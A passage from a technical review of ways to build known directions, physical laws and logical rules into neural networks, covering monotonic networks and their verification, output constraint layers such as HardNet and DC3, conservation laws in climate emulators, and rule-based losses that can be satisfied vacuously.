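| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 10.14 | 0.163 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 13.34 | 0.161 |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid units | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 10.31 | 0.154 |
| Expressive monotonic network (2023) | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 7.58 | 0.160 |
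| Scalable monotonic network (2024) | 69.3% | 65.0% | 88% | 7.44 | 0.150 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 7.34 | 0.149 |

The new design matched or beat the others in every comparison, but often by very little. On COMPAS, its lead over plain non-negative weights with sigmoid units is 0.2 percentage points, which is two or three people in the usual test set of 1,235. The improvement over that simple design is much clearer on AutoMPG and Heart Disease. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), a later paper on networks that learn a curve for every connection, also found no overall winner. It reports a tiny lead on COMPAS and second place on Heart Disease.

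Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, objects to another common comparison, between a monotonic network and an unconstrained one. Banks often summarise a customer's history with figures like the average and highest balance, then feed them to boosted decision trees with fixed directions. The summaries rise with every monthly balance and the score rises with every summary, so the pipeline is already monotonic. A new network should therefore be compared with that pipeline, not with an unconstrained model the bank could not use. In Tan's simulations, a learned monotonic network was about as accurate as the engineered summaries in many cases. It had an advantage when the summaries covered the wrong time scales or when inputs went beyond the training range, where the trees' scores stopped changing.

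### Training freely, then verifying

Non-negative weights are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. Consider

f(x) = 2 max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

f never decreases, even though one weight is negative. Its slope is 0 when x is below 0, 2 between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1. The slope would be −1 if the second unit were on while the first was off, but this can't happen because x would have to be both above 1 and below 0.

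In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) automate this reasoning. In a two-layer ReLU network, the slope for an input depends only on which hidden units are on. They give each unit a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and add linear conditions to exclude combinations that no input can produce. A mixed-integer solver then finds the smallest slope over the permitted range of inputs. If that slope is at least zero, the network is certified as monotonic throughout the range.

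Liu and colleagues train the network with a penalty on negative slopes at 1,024 random points per step, then run the solver to certify it. If the network fails, they multiply the penalty weight by 10 and train again. They also require slightly positive slopes, because otherwise the smallest slope always ends up just below zero.

Certifying a network with 100 hidden units took under four seconds on a machine with 48 processor cores, but an exact solution becomes impractical at around 1,000 units. For deeper networks, the method requires each pair of layers to be monotonic separately, which rules out some networks that are monotonic only as a whole.

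In one certified network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a constrained input to the output had a negative product of weights, so a check of the signs would have rejected it. Allowing such paths seemed to help. On COMPAS, the certified networks reached 68.8% accuracy, against 67.3% for non-negative weights in the same structure. But Sartor and colleagues later got 69.3% from non-negative weights with sigmoid units, so the original gap was probably partly due to a weak baseline.

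Liu and colleagues also show why spot checks are not enough. They took one defendant from COMPAS and varied four counts of past offences one at a time. The predicted risk never fell as a count rose, but a combination of lower counts gave the same defendant a higher risk. The checks missed this because they covered only four lines through a four-dimensional space.

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, instead repair predictions as they are made. Suppose a network values a house at $200,000 with two rooms, $260,000 with three, $240,000 with four and $300,000 with five. Their upper envelope replaces each prediction with the highest prediction for any otherwise identical house with the same number of rooms or fewer, so the four-room house gets $260,000. Adding a room only adds houses to the comparison, so the repaired price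 can never fall. A lower envelope would instead reduce the three-room house to $240,000.

Such repairs were often necessary. On AutoMPG, up to half of the records had a counterexample, meaning a matching input that violated monotonicity, and the share reached 98% elsewhere. The envelope changed accuracy very little. The solver needed a few seconds for each prediction, while finding the worst violation anywhere for a single feature took 48 minutes. A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable for a hospital admission but not for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second.

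The researchers also added counterexamples to the training data and retrained. On average, this removed 62% of the counterexamples in the test data, so guaranteeing the direction of the effect still required the envelope. Combining retraining with the envelope reduced the squared error on Boston Housing from 14.37 to 11.07 when they constrained the effect of crime. The errors varied by two or three units between runs, which makes the smaller gains on other features and data sets hard to interpret.

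### How hard verification can get

Checking monotonicity is difficult in general, whatever solver one uses. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves this by turning logic puzzles into networks. For any puzzle with yes-or-no variables, one can build a ReLU network g(z) that is zero everywhere if the puzzle has no solution and positive somewhere if it has one. Now add an input t between 0 and 1 and compute

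max(0, g(z) − t).

If g is zero everywhere, this output is too, so it is monotonic in t. If g(z) equals some positive c, raising t from 0 to c lowers the output from c to 0. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore also solve every puzzle of this kind, and computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The problem is co-NP-complete, which *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already established for ReLU.

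Wurm's new result is that monotonicity is even harder to check in sigmoidal networks. The problem is ∀ℝ-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether any given statement about polynomials is true for all real numbers. A ReLU unit is either on or off, so a solver can in principle try every combination, but a sigmoid unit has no finite set of states to try. Liu and colleagues suggest bounding smooth activations with straight line segments, but a check based on bounds may fail to certify a network that is monotonic.

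These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be easy to verify. They are still a reason to build monotonicity into the network. Verifying an arbitrary sigmoidal network is the harder problem, but one with non-negative weights needs no solver to show that it is monotonic.

In practice, engineers may check the direction of an effect for only some inputs. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes how engineers verified a network that detects wildfires. For each pair of a background image b and a target t, they added a layer that computes b + s × t and checked how the network responded as the intensity s increased. Each check covers every intensity in the range, but only for that background and target.

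### Certifying a whole system

A known direction can also make it much easier to prove that a physical system is safe. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) considers systems in which a higher state now never leads to a lower state later. In its motorway traffic model, for example, having more cars on any stretch of road never leads to fewer cars later.

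They train a network B, called a barrier certificate, to be low in the starting states and high in the unsafe ones. If the system can never move from below a threshold δ to above it, it can never become unsafe. Checking this for every state is impossible, so they divide the states into boxes. In the simplest version, they check for each box that

if B(lowest corner) ≤ δ, then B(next state from the highest corner) ≤ δ.

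Both the system and B are monotonic, so no state in the box can lead to a higher value than the box's highest corner does. One check therefore covers infinitely many states. B is monotonic by construction because it combines non-negative weights with maximums and minimums.

The method certified a simulated power network with 13,659 states after 13,666 queries to the simulator, in about 13 minutes. One rival method ran out of memory and another had not converged after 12 hours. The training can fail to find a certificate, in which case the result is inconclusive.

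The certificate depends on the system itself being monotonic. Alavi and colleagues base this assumption on physical laws or the system's structure, and they note that competition and inhibition make many real systems non-monotonic. One can embed such a system in a larger monotonic one. If the assumption is wrong, the certificate is invalid because the highest corner may not be the worst case.

### Monotonicity as an ethical rule

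The direction of an effect can also come from a rule that people want a model to follow regardless of the data, rather than from knowledge of how the world works. Wang and Gupta use monotonicity to impose such rules, and call these constraints deontological because they concern how a model treats each person rather than its overall results. One rule is to avoid penalising people for good attributes, and another is to favour the less fortunate when all else is equal. They suggest, for example, larger fines for worse parking offences, higher pay for babysitters who work longer, and priority for emergency patients who have waited longer.

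In the law school example, models predict whether students will pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and their score on the LSAT, the admission test. For students with an LSAT score of 15, a neural network predicted a better result with a grade average of 2.7 than with 3.5. For students with an average of 2.5, it predicted a better result with an LSAT score of 10 than with 15. Few of the 19,064 training examples had grades and scores close to these. For funding proposals from schools, the constraints favoured poorer schools and projects that would reach more students.

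The table shows what the constraints cost. All the models in it are additive ones, with a separate curve for each input.

| Task | Inputs | Constrained inputs | Test result without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 2 | 2 | 94.89% accuracy | 94.97% |
| Credit default | 2 | 1 | 81.55% accuracy | 81.60% |
| Credit default | 24 | 6 | 82.02% accuracy | 80.86% |
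| School funding | 2 | 2 | AUC 0.517 | 0.518 |
| School funding | 28 | 2 | AUC 0.746 | 0.746 |

Wang and Gupta attribute the one visible drop in test accuracy, for credit default with 24 inputs, to the randomness of the sample, because training accuracy hardly changed. But the drop amounts to about 70 of the 6,000 people in the test set, which looks too large to be due to chance if both models were tested on the same people.

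It is less clear whether the law requires such constraints. Wurm writes that regulation imposes them in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of medicine. Tan, whose account is more specific, finds that American supervisory guidance requires sound and explainable models, and calls strict monotonicity in every input a "normative commitment", not a regulatory mandate.

Following the rule for each individual does not guarantee the same result for groups. Suppose one state funds 30% of its poorer schools and 20% of its richer ones, while another funds 12% and 10%. Poorer schools do better in both states. But if 90% of poorer schools are in the second state and 90% of richer schools are in the first, the overall rates are 13.8% for poorer schools and 19% for richer ones. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Wang and Gupta prove a limit on its size, which depends on how differently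 the groups are distributed. The limit is weak in this example, since it allows the richer schools' rate to be up to nine times the poorer schools' rate.

In their funding experiment, the constraints reduced such gaps. With 28 inputs, the largest gap in favour of less poor schools fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points.

### When the data pull the other way

Under a constraint on direction, the model still learns the size of the effect from the data, and this matters most in cases like asthma. In the invented figures from earlier, 6% of asthmatics and 11% of other patients die in the records, but 20% of asthmatics would die under ordinary care. If a tenth of patients have asthma, a model that has no other information about patients and must not give asthmatics the lower risk fits the records best by giving everyone the same risk, 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 11% = 10.5%. This satisfies the doctors'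 rule but underestimates the danger to asthmatics under ordinary care by almost half.

The same thing happened with a real model. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) describes boosted trees that predicted whether bladder cancer would return and had learned some effects backwards. Seven monotonic constraints removed every violation without reducing the model's ability to rank patients. For three features, however, the constraint removed the effect instead of correcting its direction. That is safer than an effect in the wrong direction, but a doctor might wrongly conclude that those features do not matter.

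The loss of accuracy from a constraint does not show whether the constraint is right, either. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) reversed the constraints on credit models built from boosted trees and found large losses of accuracy. It suggests reconsidering any constraint that reduces accuracy as much as a reversed one. This is a useful warning sign, but in the pneumonia records the correct constraint would also appear to reduce accuracy substantially, because the data favour the wrong direction.

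### Effects that change direction

Many effects have no single direction. Too little of a drug fails to treat the patient and too much is poisonous, so the risk of death is U-shaped. Suppose the risk is 10% with no drug, 2% with the right dose and 12% with an overdose, and the records contain equal numbers of each. If an expert who has seen only ordinary doses constrains the model so that more of the drug never raises the predicted risk, the allowed predictions with the lowest squared error are 10%, 7% and 7%. The model then predicts the same risk for an overdose as for the right dose, and no amount of data can correct this while the constraint is in place.

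A monotonic constraint can increase error even when the true relationship is only mildly non-monotonic. In simulations for *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection* (2026) where the true risk dipped slightly, a monotonic curve had an error of 0.687, compared with 0.589 for an unconstrained one. Even when the true risk was monotonic, the constraint did not improve the fit under ordinary smoothing, because the unconstrained curves already rose throughout. It helped when there was almost no smoothing. The simulations used smooth statistical curves rather than neural networks, but the results suggest that a correct constraint mainly helps models that would otherwise overfit.

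If the best dose is known, one can replace the dose with two inputs, the amount below the best dose and the amount above it, and require the predicted risk to rise with both. The difficulty is then finding the best dose, which may differ between patients, for example with kidney function.

### Inputs that move together

Monotonicity compares two cases that differ in one input, but in practice several inputs often change at once. Suppose a credit score never falls as income rises, with debt held fixed. The score may still fall for someone who gets a pay rise and then takes out a mortgage, and this doesn't violate the constraint. An expert who says that higher earners are safer borrowers may be thinking of everything that tends to come with a higher income, but the constraint covers only the effect of income alone.

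The full credit model of Wang and Gupta includes repayment status for each of six months, and these inputs cannot vary independently. A person who is three months behind in September must have been about two months behind in August, so the September figure could not change much on its own. But the model is constrained in the same direction for all six months, so the predicted risk cannot fall when several months' figures change together, as long as none of them goes down and nothing else changes. Constraining every input that changes with the one of interest therefore extends the guarantee to more realistic changes.

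That works only if an expert knows the direction for each of those inputs. Wang and Gupta warn that the method is fully effective only when all relevant features are identified and constrained. In the pneumonia records, a network that is monotonic in asthma could still learn that wheezing lowers the risk. An asthmatic who wheezes could then get a lower score than a patient with neither condition, even though the network satisfies the asthma constraint for every input.

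## Forcing every output to obey a known law or limit

A monotonic network controls how an output responds to an input, but many laws and limits concern the outputs themselves. A power station cannot exceed its capacity, and a model of the atmosphere must not create water. To enforce such a rule, a programmer can add a constraint layer, a fixed final step that moves the network's initial output into the permitted set. This step has to be differentiable because training adjusts each weight according to how it affects the error in the corrected output.

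*Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of this approach, in which a network locates a nose in a photograph without ever placing it outside a given triangle. The network produces three numbers, the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, and a layer returns the weighted average of the triangle's corners, which always lies inside the triangle. The method requires a list of every corner of the allowed region, and a box in 20 dimensions has over a million corners.

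### Moving an output onto a linear limit

Other methods work from the limits instead of the corners. Suppose that the outputs y must satisfy a · y ≤ b, where a lists a coefficient for each output. The nearest permitted point is

y − a × max(0, a · y − b) / ‖a‖².

If the sum of the outputs may not exceed 5, then a = (1, 1), b = 5 and ‖a‖² = 2. When the network produces (3, 4), the sum is 7, which is 2 over the limit, so the layer subtracts 2/2 = 1 from each output and returns (2, 3). It would leave (1, 2) unchanged because that sum is within the limit.

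With several limits, there is generally no simple formula for the nearest permitted point. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, use a formula that finds a permitted point but not always the nearest one:

y + A⁺[max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Each row of A holds the coefficients of one rule, and l and u list the lower and upper limits. Setting a rule's two limits equal makes it an equation. A, l and u can all vary with the network's input. The formula moves the value of each broken rule exactly to the limit it violated and leaves the values of the other rules unchanged.

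Suppose the first output must also be at least 2.5. The earlier answer, (2, 3), breaks this rule. HardNet keeps the first output at 3 and lowers the second, which gives (3, 2). The permitted point nearest to the proposal is (2.5, 2.5), so HardNet moves the proposal further than necessary, but it finds its answer without a search.

The formula works only if some permitted output exists and A has full row rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. A therefore cannot have more rows than there are outputs. Adding a rule that the second output must be at least 1 gives the example three rows but only two outputs. HardNet would then have to keep the first output at 3 and the second at 4 while lowering their sum to 5, which is impossible, even though (3, 2) satisfies all three rules.

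Min and Azizan prove that the layer does not limit what a network can learn, as long as the target function obeys the rules. When the true answer breaks a rule, the network cannot produce it, whatever its weights.

### Completion, correction and the first benchmarks

The main comparison in their experiments is DC3, a 2021 method by Priya Donti, David Rolnick and Zico Kolter. A DC3 network predicts only some of the outputs and calculates the rest from the equations they must satisfy, a step called completion. It then reduces any violations of the inequalities in small gradient steps, called correction, and the result depends on the number and size of those steps. Completion can also fail when the equation changes with the input. For example, the equation x × y₁ + (x − 1) × y₂ = 1 fixes y₂ and leaves y₁ undetermined at x = 0, and does the reverse at x = 1, so neither output can always be calculated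 from the other.

The table shows three tests by Min and Azizan. In the first, networks learned a curve that had to avoid certain regions. In the second, they solved optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. A conventional solver reached −14.28 on these problems (lower is better). In the third, the networks steered a simulated robot around two obstacles.

| Test | Ordinary network | Penalty | DC3 | HardNet |
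|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve: mean squared error | 1.85 | 2.36 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| Curve: largest violation | 3.16 | 3.70 | 2.31 | 0 |
| Optimisation: value reached | −27.43 | −13.13 | −12.57 | −14.10 |
| Optimisation: largest violation of an equation | 15.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot: cost of the route | 422 | 480 | 480 | 519 |
| Robot: largest violation | 158 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 |

The curve test favours a hard constraint because the 50 training examples lay between −1.2 and 1.2, while the test ran from −2 to 2. The limits applied across the whole test range, so they supplied information where there were no examples. The penalty applied only at the training examples and did worse than using no penalty.

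In the optimisation test, the ordinary network's value of −27.43 looks excellent only because the network broke every equation. HardNet's value was within about 1% of the conventional solver's, and it took 7 milliseconds instead of 1,182. Training it took 22 minutes, compared with just over one minute for the ordinary network. On the robot test, the routes with zero violations scored about 8% worse than those from the penalty method and DC3. In the published example, the routes from those two methods also appeared to avoid the obstacles, but they violated a safety condition stricter than avoiding a collision.

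### Too many limits, or separate regions

CAffNet, a trainable layer by Zhao and colleagues, does not need the rank condition. For every combination of limits no larger than the number of outputs, it finds a point where all the limits in that combination hold exactly. It discards the points that break any other limit and returns the remaining point nearest to the proposal. When a combination allows more than one point, such as any position along an edge, a second network learns which one to choose.

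The number of combinations grows quickly. One test had five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. Writing each equation as two inequalities gives 11 limits and 1,023 combinations. CAffNet violated no limits but took about 1,298 milliseconds on the test set. HardNet took 1.8 milliseconds but broke nearly every equation by a small amount. A version of CAffNet with fewer combinations took 45% less time. Zhao and colleagues deliberately used more limits than outputs in every test, so HardNet's violations occurred outside its stated conditions.

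Their robot experiment also gives a reason to train with the layer in place. When they added the layer only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. With it active during training, the robot arrived near the goal without breaking any limit.

Linear limits that must all hold at once describe a single region without gaps or dents. Some problems have several separate permitted regions. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes hits it. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles this with a second network that estimates how far the proposal lies from each region. The layer then moves the proposal into the region with the smallest estimate. A poor estimate may lead to an inefficient choice but not a forbidden one, because the layer excludes empty regions and all the others are permitted.

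Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on a simple simulated object that moves along a line. Actions were permitted only if they kept the object within a set of supposedly safe states. When a solver had verified this set, none of the 3,000 simulated runs broke a safety rule. With an unverified set, 20 runs (0.667%) did, because the set included states from which no permitted action existed. Chung and Kousik say the controller needs a backup in such states. They have tried the method only on problems with few dimensions.

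### Curved limits

Many physical laws are not linear. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, replace each curved limit with a straight approximation at the current output, take a correction step, and repeat. Each step is

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y),

where r(y) lists the violations, J holds the slopes of the rules, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number that shortens the steps. Suppose that a single output must satisfy y² ≤ 4 and the network proposes 3. The violation is 5 and the slope is 6, so with ε = 0.3 the first step is 6 × 5 / 36.3, or about 0.83. The output goes from 3 to 2.174, then to 2.010 and 2.0002. It approaches 2 without quite reaching it.

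Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violations shrink towards zero if a permitted output exists, the rules are smooth enough, ε is large enough, and the total violation has a clear downhill slope everywhere except at its minimum. The last condition fails at the exact centre of a round obstacle, where the slope is zero, so the rule about the obstacle produces no step.

One test of HardNet++ was to plan ten steps of a robot's motion, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. Over 100 starting positions, the objective value of its plans averaged 1.4% above the minimum, compared with 13.6% for DC3 and 24.8% for a penalty method. Its largest violation of the obstacle rule was 0.006, compared with 0.066 for DC3. But DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly by completion, while HardNet++ missed them by up to 0.058. Which error matters more depends on the use. A robot may be unable to follow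 a plan that even slightly breaks the laws of motion.

The 500 steps in that test take a lot of computation on larger problems. In *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, Goertzen, Bae and Azizan (2026) proposed reducing it by leaving out inequalities that are far from being violated and checking again at every step. They tested this on finding the cheapest way to run a standard 118-node power grid, a problem with 344 variables and 835 constraints. Screening kept an average of only 21.5 of the 372 constraints on power-line flow at each step, and cut the time for each case from 34.4 milliseconds to 6.1. Constraint violations were similar, and costs were within 0.2% of the conventional solver's on average.

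Most of the time saved came from needing 100 steps instead of 500. Without screening, 100 steps took 7.5 milliseconds, only slightly longer than with it, but the resulting plans were about 3% cheaper than the conventional solver's. Goertzen and colleagues took this to mean that the plans still broke the rules. The conventional solver took 11.4 seconds per case, though it ran on two processor cores while the network handled all 200 cases together on a graphics chip.

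Screening can make the answer for one case depend on which other cases the layer processes with it, because the layer keeps any limit that matters for at least one case in the batch. This may be harmless on a power grid, but in a hospital it would be hard to explain why a patient's score changed when the computer processed their case with different patients' cases.

### Solving for the weights

One can choose weights that never produce a forbidden output, instead of correcting outputs afterwards. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) trains all the layers except the last with ordinary gradient descent. For the last layer, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints looks for weights that make the output obey the rule for every value the earlier layers could send. The method also accepts logical rules, such as refusing a loan to anyone with a low salary and no credit history.

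In one test, networks predicted five kinds of household expense. The total had to be less than the household's income, and spending on going out had to be less than 5% of that income. A network trained with a penalty for breaking these rules obeyed them for 93.5% of households, but for 97% of households the researchers could find similar inputs for which it broke them. DeepSaDe always obeyed the rules, but its squared error was higher (38.4 against 30.5) and training took 28 hours instead of four minutes. Across all five tests, DeepSaDe took 10 to 500 times as long to train as the alternatives.

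This seems hard to justify for the household rules. They are two linear limits on five outputs, so HardNet's formula should apply. DeepSaDe is more useful for rules that do not fit such a formula. Its guarantee also covers only a chosen range of inputs, by default the range of the training data, which would exclude a household richer than any on record.

| Method | Rules it accepts | What it guarantees |
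|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Independent linear limits, no more than the number of outputs | Exact for every input |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear limits | Exact for every input |
| ShardNet | Several regions, each with linear limits | Exact wherever a permitted output exists |
| DC3 | Linear and curved limits | Violations shrink with more steps, for linear limits only |
| HardNet++, with or without screening | Linear and curved limits | Violations shrink below any tolerance, under conditions on the rules |
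| DeepSaDe | Rules that its solver can handle | Exact within a bounded range of inputs |

Azizan's group designed HardNet and HardNet++ and also ran the comparisons with DC3 described here. The group reports tuning DC3 for the HardNet++ test, but DC3 is so sensitive to its settings that it may do better when its inventors tune it.

### Conservation laws in a climate model

Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns 10 to 100 kilometres wide, too wide to show individual clouds. Researchers therefore train networks to imitate detailed simulations of convection, the rising of warm, moist air, and use them inside the climate models. An ordinary network may create or destroy a little energy at every step. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) warn in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* that, over a long projection, this error could exceed the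 extra energy that greenhouse gases trap.

Their network takes 304 numbers describing a column of air and predicts over 200 others, including how fast convection heats and moistens the air at 30 heights. The outputs have to conserve energy, water, and two kinds of radiation, and each of these four laws is a linear equation. The network predicts all but four of the outputs, and fixed layers calculate the last four from the equations, much as in DC3's completion step. Training used 42 million samples from a simulated planet covered by ocean.

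The constrained network satisfied the laws to within about a billionth of a percent, and its mean squared error was within 3% of the unconstrained network's. The unconstrained network sometimes violated the laws more than a simple linear regression did. Penalties reduced the violations, but the error rose as the penalty weight increased.

A conservation law might seem bound to make predictions more accurate. But if the true values satisfy a linear law with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, enforcing it on the predictions only guarantees that

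c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … = 0,

where each e is the error in one output. The errors have to cancel, and they can do so at any size. If two quantities must add up to 10 and the true values are 4 and 6, a prediction of 9 and 1 obeys the law perfectly. In the climate network, the constraint improved the combined heating and moistening term in the energy equation, but not the separate parts of that term. The four calculated outputs also had larger errors than the rest, until Beucler and colleagues gave them more weight in the loss.

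Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*, then tested the networks on a planet whose surface was 4°C warmer. In the tropics, where conditions went beyond anything in the training data, the networks made extremely large errors, such as overestimating how much convection moistens the air by a factor of five. The unconstrained network, the one with a penalty and the one with built-in conservation laws all failed in this way. The network with built-in laws still conserved energy and water, because its structure enforces conservation.

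### Rewriting the inputs so that the relationship stays the same

The same paper proposes a different use of physical knowledge. Warm air can hold much more water vapour than cool air. A kilogram of air holds at most about 20 grams at 25°C and about 25 grams at 29°C. If the air is 80% saturated, it contains 16 grams at the lower temperature and 20 at the higher one. A network that receives the amount of vapour may therefore meet values in a warmer climate that it never met in training. Beucler and colleagues give it the relative humidity instead,

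RH ≈ q / q\*(T),

where q is the amount of vapour and q\*(T) is the most that air at temperature T can hold. In the example, RH is 80% at both temperatures. Physicists expect relative humidity to change fairly little as the climate warms, so the network now has to deal with familiar values.

The researchers also rescaled the outputs by dividing the heating and moistening by the average flow of energy from the surface at the given temperature. The network then predicts how convection distributes this energy among the layers of the atmosphere, and a separate calculation restores the total. They call the goal a "climate-invariant mapping", a relationship between inputs and outputs that is the same in every climate.

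Both changes substantially improved the predictions for the warmer tropics, though the paper shows this only as curves, without a summary number. Errors remained because convection reaches higher in a warmer atmosphere, and Beucler and colleagues suggest rescaling height as well. They found the two successful changes by trial and error. If they used the warmer simulation to choose between candidates, the test was easier than a real forecast, where nobody has data from the future climate. They acknowledge that training on both climates would have been the simplest solution, but it would not have resembled predicting a future climate from present observations.

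Rewriting the inputs helped more with distribution shift than enforcing conservation laws did. A conservation law rules out some wrong answers in every climate, but the network can still learn a relationship that holds in only one. Using relative humidity as an input brings the learned relationship closer to the physical mechanism, which does not change between climates. This offers no guarantee, because it works only to the extent that relative humidity stays within the range the network saw in training.

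### Permitted but wrong

A constraint layer has the same weakness on the asthma rule as a monotonic network. If a network predicts a risk of 11% for a patient without asthma and 6% for the same patient with it, the nearest permitted pair is 8.5% and 8.5%, far below the 20% in the earlier example. HardNet always moves an output that breaks a rule exactly to the rule's limit, but the true answer may lie well inside the permitted range.

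Correction can also hide a network's failure. In the first example, the layer turned (3, 4) into (2, 3), but it would do the same to (103, 104). Someone who sees only the final output cannot tell a slight overshoot from a complete breakdown. Without the layer, a sum of 207 would have alerted anyone who knew the limit was 5.

A violation of a true law proves that a prediction is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer, and forcing outputs to obey the law removes this evidence. If two quantities must add up to 10 and a network predicts 9 and 3, its errors total at least 2. The layer that enforces the law changes the prediction to 8 and 2, which passes the check. If the true values are 4 and 6, the prediction is still badly wrong, but the check no longer detects the error.

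One remedy is to record how far the layer moves each proposal and raise an alarm when the distance is unusual. The alarm needs a baseline from ordinary cases, because training with the layer in place does not by itself keep the network's proposals near the permitted set. For example, the layer maps (3, 4) and (103, 104) to the same result, so both proposals have the same loss.

Recording corrections would not have worked for the climate network because it calculates four of its outputs directly from the laws, leaving no uncorrected values to compare them with. Monitoring energy and water would not have revealed the error on the warmer planet either, since both balanced perfectly while the moistening was five times too strong. An unconstrained network running alongside could serve as a check, since its violations would still be visible, but it might also obey the laws by chance and still be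 wrong.

Zhao and colleagues warn that their layer guarantees only that outputs satisfy the specified constraints. It does not ensure that the list of constraints is complete, that the model of the system is accurate, or that conditions in use match those in training. They recommend independent validation and monitoring for safety-critical uses.

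## Logical rules, and networks that satisfy them for the wrong reason

Experts often state what they know as logical rules instead of numerical limits. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time, and anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks that interpret driving videos learn such rules from examples.

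The data consist of 22 videos of about eight minutes each, with boxes around road users and traffic lights. Each box has some of 41 labels, which describe what is in the box, what it is doing and where it is. Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 rules for these labels. Of these, 214 prohibit two labels from applying to the same box, and most of the others list the possibilities, as the rule about crossing the road does.

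They kept a rule only if every labelled box obeyed it. This excluded "pedestrians should cross at crossings", since pedestrians don't always do so. It even excluded the rule that nothing can move towards and away at once, because some human labels were wrong. The final rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

The researchers then trained six established networks. Each network gives every label a score between 0 and 1 and predicts the labels whose scores exceed a threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the share reached 99%. All six networks sometimes labelled a traffic light as both red and green.

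Many of these violations probably come from missing labels rather than contradictory ones. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules: every box must contain something, and everything except a traffic light must have a location. The networks broke about two rules per prediction, and the share of faulty predictions was highest at the highest threshold, where the fewest labels are accepted. A missing location seems less alarming than a light labelled both red and green, but the two count equally toward the headline figure.

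### Changing the loss and correcting the output

Giunchiglia and colleagues tried adding a penalty for broken rules, correcting the finished output, and doing both. They measured accuracy with mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network places boxes correctly and gives the right labels high scores. The table shows the results for their most accurate network.

| Version | Accuracy | Predictions that break a rule |
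|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.78 | At least 92% |
| With penalty | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| With correction | 30.78 | None |
| With both | 31.81 | None |

The penalty made the network slightly more accurate but hardly reduced the violations, while the correction removed the violations and left accuracy unchanged. The researchers tried nine variants of each network and reported the best setting for each variant, so some of the smaller gains may be due to selection.

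The correction uses a solver to find the permitted set of labels with the smallest total penalty for changing the network's predictions. This is a hard problem in general, but here the solver needed about a millisecond at most. The choice of penalty affects accuracy. Suppose that a network scores a light 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green, with a threshold of 0.5. Removing either label satisfies the rule, so a solver that changes as few labels as possible may remove red. This policy reduced the accuracy of all six networks. Another policy sets a larger penalty for changing a label if the network usually predicts it well and is confident about it in this case. That policy never reduced accuracy. A later design from Giunchiglia's group, the CCN+ layer of 2024, builds the rules into the network's output layer so that every output complies.

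### How a rule becomes a loss

To penalise a broken rule, a programmer has to turn it into a formula with a slope. Take the rule "if a pedestrian is crossing, brake". Suppose that a network gives a probability *p* of 0.9 that a pedestrian is crossing and a probability *b* of 0.2 that the car should brake. The only case that breaks the rule is a crossing pedestrian and no braking. If we treat the two predictions as independent, the probability of that case is

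p × (1 − b) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Training can reduce the probability of a violation to 0.09 by raising *b* to 0.9. But it can instead reduce it to 0.08 by lowering *p* to 0.1, which leaves the car no more likely to brake than before.

Training pushes harder towards whichever change reduces the penalty faster. The penalty falls at a rate of *p* as *b* rises, and at a rate of 1 − *b* as *p* falls. In the example these rates are 0.9 and 0.8, so training pushes a little harder towards braking. If the network were less sure about the pedestrian, with *p* = 0.6, the rates would be 0.6 and 0.8, and training would push harder towards missing the pedestrian. This happens whenever *p* + *b* is below 1, so it is most likely when the network is already unsure, for instance about a pedestrian in the dark.

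A rule of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the network itself predicts whether P is true, it can therefore satisfy the rule by never predicting P, which is known as empty satisfaction. The asthma rule doesn't have this problem, because asthma is an input from the patient's record and training cannot change it.

### Upside-down sixes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated empty satisfaction with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from every 6 in the training data and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, then the image is a 6. The table compares a network trained without the rule, one trained with DL2, an established method for translating rules into losses, and one trained with their own method. The last three columns cover only images of 6.

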